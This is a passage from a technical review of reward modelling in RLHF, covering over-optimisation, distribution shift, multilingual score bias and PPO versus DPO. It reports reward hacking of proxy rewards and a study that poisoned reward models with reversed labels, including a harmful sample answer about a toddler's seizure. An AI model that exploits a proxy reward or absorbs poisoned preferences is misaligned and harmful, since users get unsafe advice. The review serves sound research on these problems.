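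The last column of the table shows results for a penalty on the size of the policy gradient, which beat the KL penalty in every row. This gradient penalty lets the policy move freely but steers training away from places where a small change in the policy sharply changes the proxy reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that over-optimised answers often sit on narrow peaks in the proxy reward, because true quality seldom changes that abruptly. The gradient penalty does not protect against a broad error, such as a reward model that prefers longer answers at every length, and they acknowledge that it could even favour such errors.

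Moving the penalty's reference point can help more than weakening the penalty. Some developers periodically reset $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the current policy, so that the penalty limits how far the policy moves between resets instead of how far it moves in total. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model, resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1% and that of Qwen 0.5B from 54.1% to 70.2%, though Qwen 1.5B stayed at about 82%. In theory, training with $i$ resets has the same optimum as a single run with the penalty divided by $i$. But no fixed penalty matched the resets for Pythia 1B, which suggests that the result depends on the course of training as well as on the optimum.

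### Reweighting the old comparisons

The direct remedy for response shift is to have people rank the new policy's answers, which a later section covers along with combining several reward models. Off-policy corrected reward modelling tries to get some of the benefit from the old labels. Among the answers that people have already ranked, some resemble what the policy writes now more than others do, and the method gives those more weight when it refits the reward model. In its pure form, the weight of a pair is

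$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_1$ is the starting model that wrote the answers. With these weights and enough data, the reward model converges on $\theta^*$, the best fit for the current policy's answers. In the length example, the few ranked answers above 300 words would come to dominate, if the starting model had ever written any.

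Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama refit the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy each time. The table shows win rates against reference answers, measured with a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters. The corrected runs had three rounds of training.

| Task | Policy | Starting model | DPO | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected |
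|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Ordinary RLHF did worse than DPO in three of the six comparisons, which is the second harm. The corrected version beat DPO in all six. Only the first row averages several runs. The 47.3% for Pythia 2.8B may be partly due to an untuned KL penalty, since a tuned GRPO run in the 2026 paper on gradient regularisation reached 68.5% with the same model and task, about the same as DPO.

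In a separate run with Pythia 1B, about two-thirds of the improvement came from moving the KL reference. Ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with a moved reference and the original reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method, which also corrects the reward model, reached 71.7%. The remaining gain of about four points comes from single runs, on a task where repeated runs of the same method varied by about three points.

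The published settings make it doubtful that the reweighting itself had much effect. The raw weights are unusable because a pair of answers can easily become $e^{50}$ times more likely under the new policy, and one such pair would outweigh the rest of the dataset. The researchers therefore capped the likelihood ratio at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is then $10^{0.001} \approx 1.002$, and even a pair that has become $e^{50}$ times less likely has a weight of 0.95. The ablation doesn't include a reward model refitted with equal weights, which would have been a useful control.

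The method lengthened training only modestly, from 549 to 653 minutes. The improvement was similar, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences instead of the gold model. In one run, a fourth round of training added 2.7 points and a fifth added only half a point. But the method needs the probability that the original model gave to each ranked answer, which developers often lack for public datasets that mix answers from many models. Reweighting also can't supply information about kinds of answers that nobody ranked.

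### Making old and new answers look alike to the reward model

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method that trains the reward model on the policy's new answers without needing labels for them. It adds a second output to the reward model, a critic that learns to distinguish the ranked answers from the policy's current ones. The rest of the network learns features that make this distinction harder, while still learning to predict the labels on the old pairs. If this works, the features no longer depend on whether an answer is old or new, so what the reward model learned about quality is more likely to apply to the new answers.

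The supporting theorem bounds the reward model's error on new answers by its error on old ones plus a term for the distance between them:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \;\leq\; \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, and $K$ limits how fast the reward can change from one answer to a nearby one. The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it concerns the distance between the answers themselves, which adjusting the reward model can't change, while DIAL reduces the distance between the network's internal representations of them. The old and new representations can match perfectly overall even if the network represents bad new answers the way it represents good old ones. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a version of this problem. If the old task is to prefer fruit to vegetables and the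 new task is the reverse, the network can match the wrong groups and still satisfy both training goals.

The researchers tested DIAL on a drifting policy only once, on a small scale. They used PPO to train a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on 227 prompts that it should either answer or refuse, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 passes, they sampled one new answer per prompt and adapted the reward model to those answers. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts, though the paper only plots the gain and doesn't state its size. DIAL's better-known results, such as a rise in accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% on preference data translated from English, concern differences between datasets rather than a policy that changes during training. The adversarial training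 between critic and network can also be unstable, and the PPO runs with DIAL needed a learning rate that halved every five passes.

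## What happens when users' prompts differ from the prompts that people ranked?

A reward model can rank answers well on the kinds of prompts whose answers people ranked, but do no better than chance on other kinds. If the policy trains on those other prompts, it learns from scores that contain little or incorrect information about quality. If it doesn't, it still has to answer them after release, using what it learned from different prompts.

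### Two gaps and a medical example

Suppose people ranked answers to everyday chat prompts. The resulting reward model orders 78% of chat pairs correctly, but only 48% of pairs of medical answers. On a test set that is 90% chat and 10% medical, its accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 78\% + 0.1 \times 48\% = 75\%$$

A reward model that ranks 78% of chat pairs and 48% of medical pairs correctly scores 75% overall on a test that is 90% chat and 10% medical, and 63% on an even mix. Neither overall figure shows that the model ranks medical answers slightly worse than chance. The overall score is also a poor guide to what to fix. On the 90/10 test, raising chat accuracy from 78% to 84% would lift the score to 80.4%, while raising medical accuracy from 48% to 78% would lift it only to 78%. Breaking the score down by topic helps, but a test of 1,000 pairs would include only about 100 medical ones. Accuracy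 measured on 100 pairs typically varies by about five points by chance, so 48% would be hard to tell from 55%.

The 48% is invented but plausible. *MedPRMBench* (2026) reports that a reward model built for medicine was 55% and 53% accurate on two categories of error, though that model scores single reasoning steps rather than pairs of answers. Matching medical preferences might not be enough to make answers safe, since *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) argues that pairwise preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

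The effect of the reward model's 48% accuracy on the policy depends on which prompts the developer uses for reinforcement learning. If they include medical ones, the harm comes from the gap between ranked prompts and training prompts. The policy writes medical answers, the reward model scores them inaccurately, and each update passes the mistakes on to the policy. Random mistakes would do little damage at 48%, but a reward model trained on chat may have learned that people like reassurance, and so consistently overrate "nothing to worry about".

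If the developer leaves medical prompts out of training, the harm comes from the difference between training prompts and deployment prompts. The reward model never scores a medical answer, so its accuracy on medical answers doesn't matter. Training still changes the policy's medical answers, because the same parameters produce all its answers. For example, a policy that became more reassuring in chat may also become more reassuring when users ask about chest pain.

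Developers can easily add prompts like those users send to reinforcement learning, because the prompts need no labels. But if people haven't ranked any medical answers, for example, adding medical prompts only trains the policy on the reward model's inaccurate medical scores.

An average over all users can hide a loss for some of them. If RLHF raises true reward by 10 points on chat and lowers it by 4 on medical prompts, the average gain is 8.6 points for a service where 10% of prompts are medical, even though the starting model was better for medical users. The overall average falls below the starting model's only when more than 71% of prompts are medical.

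### Translated prompts and translated answers

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure prompt shift and response shift separately. They tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant, built on the small language model DeBERTa, on summaries that people had ranked. To create a shift, they machine-translated the English prompts, answers or both into French, Spanish and German.

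| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A reward model that is 80% confident about a group of pairs and right about 60% of them has an error of 20 points on that group. Translating the answers reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did, and it also made the reward model more overconfident.

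LeVine and colleagues then varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing random words. Accuracy fell faster than confidence when answers were lightly garbled, but the drop in confidence caught up when they were heavily garbled, and calibration became better than on the original text. The reward model's confidence was therefore most misleading on moderately unfamiliar answers. The researchers caution that random words don't resemble any real shift, and that the original rankings may no longer hold once the text is mostly nonsense.

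Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than expected, probably because the reward model judged the summaries largely without reference to the text being summarised. Such a model looks robust to prompt shift, but it will miss mistakes that only the prompt reveals. For example, advice to take ibuprofen may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone whose prompt mentions blood thinners. Translation also leaves a prompt's topic unchanged, so the small drop in accuracy on translated prompts doesn't imply a small drop on medical ones.

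The same paper tests a simple detector of unfamiliar inputs, which computes an "energy score" from the two rewards:

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big)$$

A high $S$ is supposed to mean that the pair is unlike the training data. LeVine and colleagues compared shifted pairs with unshifted ones. The shifted pair had the higher $S$ 63% of the time when only the prompt was translated, 73% when only the answers were, and 77% when both were. Guessing would give 50%. If their other measure has its usual definition, a threshold that accepted 95% of the unshifted pairs would also accept about 71% of pairs in which only the prompt or only the answers had changed.

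Much of the weakness comes from the formula. $S$ is always within 0.7 of the negative of the higher reward, so the detector flags any pair without a high-scoring answer, whether the answers are unfamiliar or just bad.

### Higher scores in less familiar languages

Newer reward models can fail in the opposite direction, by giving unfamiliar text higher scores. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested four reward models on the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores, and English had the lowest average. The rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. An energy-score detector would therefore tend to classify Hindi answers as more familiar to these reward models than English ones.

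Pairwise accuracy doesn't reveal this bias, because both answers in a pair are in the same language. One Skywork reward model correctly ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. With the same cut-off score for every language, 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed. One bad answer, which accepted the premise that free speech leads to hate speech, scored −4.5 in English and +3.6 in Ukrainian.

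Whether the bias matters for reinforcement learning depends on which languages the policy answers in. If all the answers to a Hindi prompt are in Hindi, they get the same bonus, which cancels when the algorithm compares each score with the average for that prompt. If the policy sometimes answers an English prompt in Hindi, only those answers get the bonus, and training may make them more common. Zhou and colleagues warn of this but didn't train a policy. They also translated each prompt along with its answers, so they didn't measure the bonus for a Hindi answer to an English prompt.

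The researchers suspect that uncertainty inflates the scores. Reward models tended to give higher scores to text that their underlying language models found harder to predict, although the language of the text still affected scores after the researchers controlled for predictability. If unfamiliar topics also inflate scores, reinforcement learning would push the policy towards answers that the reward model is least able to judge.

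Reward models have become better at ranking answers across languages. *CroCo* (2026) finds that Skywork's second-generation reward model beats older ones at picking the better answer in 23 non-English languages. Models still differ widely, at least among AI judges of images and text. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 81% across 25 languages and varied little between them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 41%.

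### Trained on one dataset, tested on another

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. The table shows their results for reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small open language model. The HH-RLHF dataset contains people's comparisons of answers from Anthropic's models, UltraFeedback contains labels from GPT-4, and Arena contains users' votes from Chatbot Arena.

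| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

Comparing reward models within a column, on the same test set, avoids confusing the effect of distribution shift with the difficulty of the test. On HH-RLHF, a reward model trained on the same dataset was right 70% of the time, while one trained on Arena votes scored 16 points lower, barely better than chance. But the UltraFeedback model did as well on Arena as the model trained on Arena, perhaps because UltraFeedback is about 15 times larger than the Arena dataset. The datasets differ in answers and labellers as well as prompts, as do the mismatched training mixtures that Malik and colleagues tested.

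Lin and colleagues mainly compared ordinary reward models with the reward implied by a DPO policy. Across nine combinations of language model and training dataset, both averaged about 77% accuracy on new pairs from their training dataset. On other datasets, the ordinary reward models averaged 66.3% and the DPO rewards 63.5%.

They also tested each kind of shift separately. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on news article summaries ranked by the same labellers. For response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts and replaced the answers with new ones from Llama 3 8B models. The ordinary reward model did better in both tests.

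The difference also affected trained policies. Starting from a DPO-trained Gemma 2B, Lin and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, used one of the two rewards to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on those pairs. The prompts came from a different collection than the ranked ones. After two rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model and to 11.1% with the DPO reward. Both policies had higher win rates than the starting model, which won 5.9% of comparisons. The DPO reward's poorer generalisation reduced the gain by about three-quarters.

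### Agent tasks and long inputs

Most preference data consist of short exchanges, but models now carry out long tasks with search engines, databases and other tools. For *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,171 pairs of complete task records, including the tool calls and their results. AI judges labelled the pairs, and people checked a sample. Six reward models that output a single score had average accuracies between 53% and 69%.

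The six models did worst at judging when an agent should refuse a harmful request, scoring between 49% and 59%. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2 with a Llama 8B base, scored 54%, although it scores 96% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. The refusal test had only 51 pairs, so the 54% could be off by several points, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

Wang and colleagues describe some recurring mistakes by the evaluators. They preferred an agent that declined because it "lacked tools" to one that declined because the request was harmful. They often overlooked a harmful last step after a long series of harmless ones, and they favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls. Reinforcement learning could easily exploit that last preference, although the researchers didn't train any agents to test this. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a test of reward models that score an agent's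 individual steps, finds that larger and more capable models do better but still need specialised training.

Accuracy can also fall as inputs get longer. In Wang and colleagues' test, it was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens, but several evaluators did worse than chance beyond 32,000. *LongRM* (2025) reports that accuracy falls much sooner, with every model it tested below 50% at 4,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues point out that studies of long inputs often lengthen the context artificially, which may explain the difference.

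### Wrong preferences that spread between topics

In the medical example, the reward model's mistakes stay within medicine, but Puri and Prakash (2026) show in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* that mistakes learned in one topic can spread to others. They further trained two Skywork reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about a single topic, either medicine or personal finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. In one pair, a parent asks about a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The sound answer says a medical professional should see the child that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to hospital.

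Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer in 799 test pairs on eight topics. After training on medical pairs, it preferred the harmful answer 86% of the time on the seven other topics, and after training on financial pairs, 97% of the time. A different language model had written the test pairs, so the reward model can't simply have learned one model's writing style.

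The effect was weaker on general questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The reward model preferred the harmful answer 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training. These rates varied widely by question. It preferred harmful answers to a question about a husband 69% and 90% of the time, but almost never preferred them for a question about historical figures.

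Scores on a standard benchmark would hardly have alarmed developers. The Llama-based reward model's score on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after medical training and to 79.0% after financial training. Both altered versions still beat the original Qwen-based reward model, which scored 77.9%. On the safety questions, the score fell from 96% to 85% after medical training and to 90% after financial training, which many developers would consider acceptable.

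Language models trained on the same data changed less, though their probabilities are only roughly comparable with reward scores. Llama 3.1 8B initially gave the harmful answer the higher probability in 25% of test pairs. DPO raised this to 67–71%, and fine-tuning on the harmful answers alone raised it to 54–56%.

The experiment used deliberately reversed labels, so it is closer to sabotage than to ordinary labelling error. Puri and Prakash didn't train a policy against the altered reward models, and they tested models from only one developer. They also found that even harmless training can have a side effect. As a control, they trained the Llama-based reward model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. It still preferred sound advice to harmful advice in about 90% of pairs, but the average gap between their scores shrank from 37 points to 3. The spread of its scores on RewardBench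 2 also shrank, but only by a factor of three to six, so rescaling would probably restore only part of the gap. Adapting a reward model to one topic can therefore weaken the training signal in others.

### What the policy carries over to new prompts

Much of what a policy learns transfers well. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), training on English prompts alone raised scores on reasoning tasks in all 14 languages tested, by 2.0 to 5.1 percentage points. The skill was the same in every language. A preference for a certain tone or length may transfer less well, because the best tone for a chat can be wrong for a medical question.

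Reinforcement learning from human feedback may make models worse at long conversations. *TurnWise* (2026) finds that ability in multi-turn conversations is distinct from ability on single prompts. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-ups, and every model got worse after the first question. GPT-5's average score fell from 75 to 59. Training mostly on single prompts would produce a pattern like this, but so would harder follow-up questions. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing each policy with its starting model on the same conversations.

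### When a guarantee carries over

Theorists describe the condition for safe transfer as coverage, meaning that every kind of prompt that matters after release must be common enough in the training data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, prove a version of this for a modified form of DPO that also trains the policy to imitate good answers. Let $d_0(x)$ and $d_1(x)$ be the probabilities of prompt $x$ in training and in deployment. The result depends on the largest ratio between them:

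$$C = \max_x \frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)}$$

If $C$ is finite and the paper's other assumptions hold, the policy falls short of the best possible policy on deployment prompts by an amount at most of order $C/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons.

The role of $C$ follows from a short argument. Let $g(x)$ be the policy's shortfall on prompt $x$. It is never negative, because the best possible policy is best on every prompt. Moving from training to deployment multiplies each prompt's weight by at most $C$, so

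$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_1}[g(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_0}\!\left[\frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)}\, g(x)\right] \leq C\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_0}[g(x)]$$

Suppose 10% of training prompts and 50% of deployment prompts are medical, and the rest are chat. Deployment share divided by training share is 5 for medical prompts and 0.56 for chat, so the largest ratio, $C$, is 5. If the policy is perfect on chat and 20 points short on medical prompts, its average shortfall is 2 points in training and 10 in deployment. Offsetting a $C$ of 5 takes 25 times as many comparisons, because the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the training set has no medical prompts, $C$ is infinite and no number of comparisons gives a guarantee.

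A separate coverage condition applies to the gap between ranked and training prompts, and the bound grows with the square of its coefficient. Here the ranked data must also cover answers, but only the kinds that a good policy would write. Bad answers can be missing because the method, unlike ordinary RLHF, is pessimistic. Among the reward models that fit the data, it favours those that give the policy's answers low scores.

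Even when the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't rule out the first harm, because it only limits how far the trained policy can fall short of the best policy. If the trained policy were 10 points short on deployment prompts and the starting model were only 8 points short, the starting model would still be better.

The conditions are also hard to check. Liu and colleagues converted each training and benchmark prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers, plotted the lists in two dimensions and concluded from the overlap that coverage approximately held. But two sets of prompts can overlap in such a plot and still be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out. A later section covers how to sample deployment prompts for direct tests.

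### Training for the worst plausible mix

If developers don't know which prompts users will send, they can train for the worst mix within some distance of their data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply this idea to reward models, PPO and DPO. Their reward model minimises

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}:\; \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{D},\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}) \leq \rho} \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta)$$

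where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}$ is the preference data, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the usual loss on data from $\mathcal{D}$, and TV is total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Going from 10% medical prompts to 50% is a distance of 0.4.

In practice, the algorithm reweights each small batch of pairs. In a batch of ten, each pair normally has a weight of 0.1. With $\rho = 0.2$, the algorithm moves all the weight from the two pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest, which then counts three times as much as usual. With $\rho = 1$, it trains only on the pair with the highest loss in each batch.

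The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma 2B and trained on 400,000 comparisons. Chat-Hard is a set of deliberately tricky chat pairs.

| Radius $\rho$ | Average | Reasoning | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

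The best average gain, 0.6 points, is within the margin of error. The Reasoning score improved by nearly five points, for reasons the researchers don't know, and the Chat-Hard score got worse. Accuracy collapsed at a radius of 0.4, which the medical example would need. Mislabelled pairs may be part of the cause, since the hardest pair in a batch is often mislabelled.

Results for policies were similarly modest. With a radius of 0.1, PPO improved from 66.9% to 68.1% on one unfamiliar benchmark and from 59.9% to 61.6% on another. With a radius of 0.2, it did slightly worse than ordinary PPO on both benchmarks. DPO tolerated larger radii and gained up to three points.

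The algorithm adds a small optimisation problem to every batch. Choosing the radius is harder, because the best value differed between reward models, PPO and DPO, and a developer can't find it without test data from the new prompts. In the paper's theory, the number of samples needed grows with the fourth power of the desired precision, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many samples. The algorithm also only reweights pairs already in the data, so it can't prepare the reward model for medical prompts if nobody has ranked any medical answers.

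## When does a simpler method do better than the full loop?

When PPO and DPO start from the same preference data, PPO usually does slightly better, provided its reward model accurately scores answers to the prompts used in PPO training. If the scores are inaccurate, PPO can do much worse than DPO. A reward model poorly suited to the policy harms best-of-N less than PPO, but best-of-N multiplies the compute needed for every reply.

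Unlike DPO, RLHF needs a separate reward model and fresh answers from the policy during training. Some developers also add more reward models or repeated rounds of ranking. Each of these additions can improve the policy but also creates new opportunities for error.

### PPO and DPO with the same labels

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran both methods on five preference datasets, starting from Tulu 2 13B, an open model fine-tuned on example answers. DPO trained the model directly on each dataset. In PPO, the model wrote answers to the same prompts, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons scored them. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories. The starting model scored 56.8.

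| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO beat DPO in all five comparisons, by 0.7 points on average. A paired test on the five differences gives a p-value of about 0.04, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The gap is also close to the variation between runs, since the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback scored 61.7 in a separate timing experiment, half a point lower. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

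The advantage varied by skill. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It scored lower on truthfulness with every dataset except UltraFeedback.

When trained on the Chatbot Arena votes, both the PPO and DPO models scored below the starting model. The safety score dropped from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. A developer who compared PPO only with DPO would have counted PPO as a success, but skipping preference training on that dataset would have been better.

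PPO is also slower than DPO. It took three days on a large cluster, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. A faster configuration cut PPO's time from 60 hours to 12, but it scored 61.1, practically the same as DPO's 61.0.

Other comparisons on HH-RLHF suggest that the size of the gap depends on the setup. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest ties. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO and a baseline called direct reward against the original instruction-tuned models. When training started from those models, DPO won 47% of decided comparisons for both Qwen and Gemma, while direct reward won 72% for Qwen and 68% for Gemma. But when training started from a Qwen model fine-tuned on examples, DPO won 82% and direct reward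 74%.

### Prompts that nobody ranked

A separate reward model can score answers to prompts that have no labels, whereas DPO in its basic form can't use those prompts. Ivison and colleagues used this to improve Tulu 2 13B on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, PPO raised accuracy from 46% to 62%.

The same freedom hurt performance in another of their experiments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy against a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback. One run used UltraFeedback prompts, and another used a mixture with extra maths and coding prompts.

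| Llama 3 8B policy | Average | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.3 | 58.6 | 56.4 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 56.2 | 55.6 |
| PPO, UltraFeedback prompts | 65.8 | 60.8 | 55.0 |
| PPO, mixed prompts | 58.9 | 40.6 | 48.2 |

Changing the prompts turned the best of the four models into the worst, below both the starting model and the DPO model. Reasoning scores fell by 20 points, truthfulness by 10 and coding by 7, although the new prompts were meant to improve maths and coding. These drops are consistent with prompt shift, but there was only one run, and unstable training could also have caused them. With the Tulu 2 policy, the same change of prompts lowered performance by only 0.4 points.

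### What fresh answers add

A direct comparison of PPO and DPO can't isolate the effect of fresh answers because the methods differ in too many other ways. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, changed only the source of the answers. They used IPO, a relative of DPO, for both versions. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset of answer pairs. The online version trained on pairs sampled from the current policy, and a proxy preference model trained on the fixed dataset picked the better answer in each pair. A larger gold model labelled the fixed dataset and evaluated the results.

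Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence, even though the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. True reward eventually fell with both methods. The proxy model's accuracy declined as the online policy moved away from the original data, so training on fresh answers also causes the response shift described in an earlier section.

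Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because it sees more varied answers. They saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and trained a new copy of the starting model on them. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling removed most of the advantage on every dataset except Chatbot Arena. The policy apparently learns most from comparisons between answers that it is likely to write at that point in training.

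Offline training on pairs of answers from the final online policy barely improved the starting model, even though that policy wrote much better answers. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. A developer who prefers DPO can therefore get some of the benefit of online training by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own answers.

The researchers didn't test PPO, and their policies were small by current standards. The gap narrowed only slowly as policy size increased to 11 billion parameters.

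### Why a detour through a reward model can help

A separate reward model is trained on the same comparisons as DPO, so it has no extra information about people's preferences, and sampling more answers from the policy adds no human judgements. It is therefore odd that the reward model helps at all. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy under idealised conditions. The main ones are that the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of preferences, that the best solution is among the available policies, and that training finds it.

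Their experiments nevertheless favoured the online method. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and used DPO's loss for both methods so that the optimiser couldn't explain the difference. For the online method, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether the researchers used all of the preference data or a small part.

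Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. To write one, a policy has to choose each word to fit the rest of the summary. If the rule for judging is simpler, a reward model can learn it more accurately from the same number of comparisons. Training against the reward model then produces a policy from that rule.

They tested this explanation on two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training gained at most about one percentage point. The second scored summaries by word overlap with a reference summary, so a perfect judge would have to know every reference. Online training gained nothing there, although further offline training still raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached a ceiling. The explanation also implies that online training's advantage should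 vanish with unlimited comparisons.

That explanation is probably incomplete. In the shuffling experiment, the proxy model had already labelled every pair, yet the policy learned much less from those labels in random order. In the summarisation experiment, though, the researchers sampled the answers once and then trained on them offline, so a developer can get a good part of the benefit without running PPO.

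### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

RLHF and DPO are no longer equivalent if the reward model or the language model is too limited for its task. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out which method then does better. They measure a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\pi^*$ the policy that scores highest on this measure. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of reward functions the reward model can represent, and $\Pi$ the set of policies the language model can represent. The results assume perfect optimisation and unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers.

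| Reward model | Policy | Which method wins |
|---|---|---|
| $r^* \in \mathcal{F}$ | $\pi^* \in \Pi$ | Neither: both reach $\pi^*$ |
| $r^* \in \mathcal{F}$ | $\pi^* \notin \Pi$ | RLHF finds the best policy in $\Pi$; DPO can do worse |
| $r^* \notin \mathcal{F}$ | $\pi^* \in \Pi$ | DPO reaches $\pi^*$; RLHF can do worse |
| $r^* \notin \mathcal{F}$ | $\pi^* \notin \Pi$ | Depends on how $\mathcal{F}$ compares with DPO's implicit rewards |

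DPO's implicit rewards are the functions $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the policies in $\Pi$. If these match $\mathcal{F}$ exactly, apart from constants that don't affect comparisons, RLHF and DPO perform equally well even when both models are too limited. In that case, DPO with fresh pairs can do better than both. If one set is strictly larger than the other, either RLHF or DPO can do better.

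A small example shows why RLHF has an advantage when the policy is limited. Suppose the starting model writes answer A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and let $\beta$ be 1. The policy can learn to make either B about 2.7 times as likely or C about 20 times as likely, relative to the other answers, but not both.

| Change | DPO loss | True reward | True reward minus penalty |
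|---|---|---|---|
| Favour B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Favour C | 0.66 | 1.23 | 0.68 |

DPO favours B because that change gives the lower loss. Of the pairs with two different answers, 92% compare A with B, so getting C right hardly affects the loss. RLHF first learns all three rewards and then favours C. Shi and colleagues prove with another example that sampling pairs from the current policy doesn't always fix DPO's problem.

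Conversely, DPO can do better when a developer saves money by using a reward model much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, but its reward model had only 6 billion. If the small model can't represent what people want, RLHF trains the policy towards the wrong objective, while DPO can use the policy's full capacity to learn those preferences.

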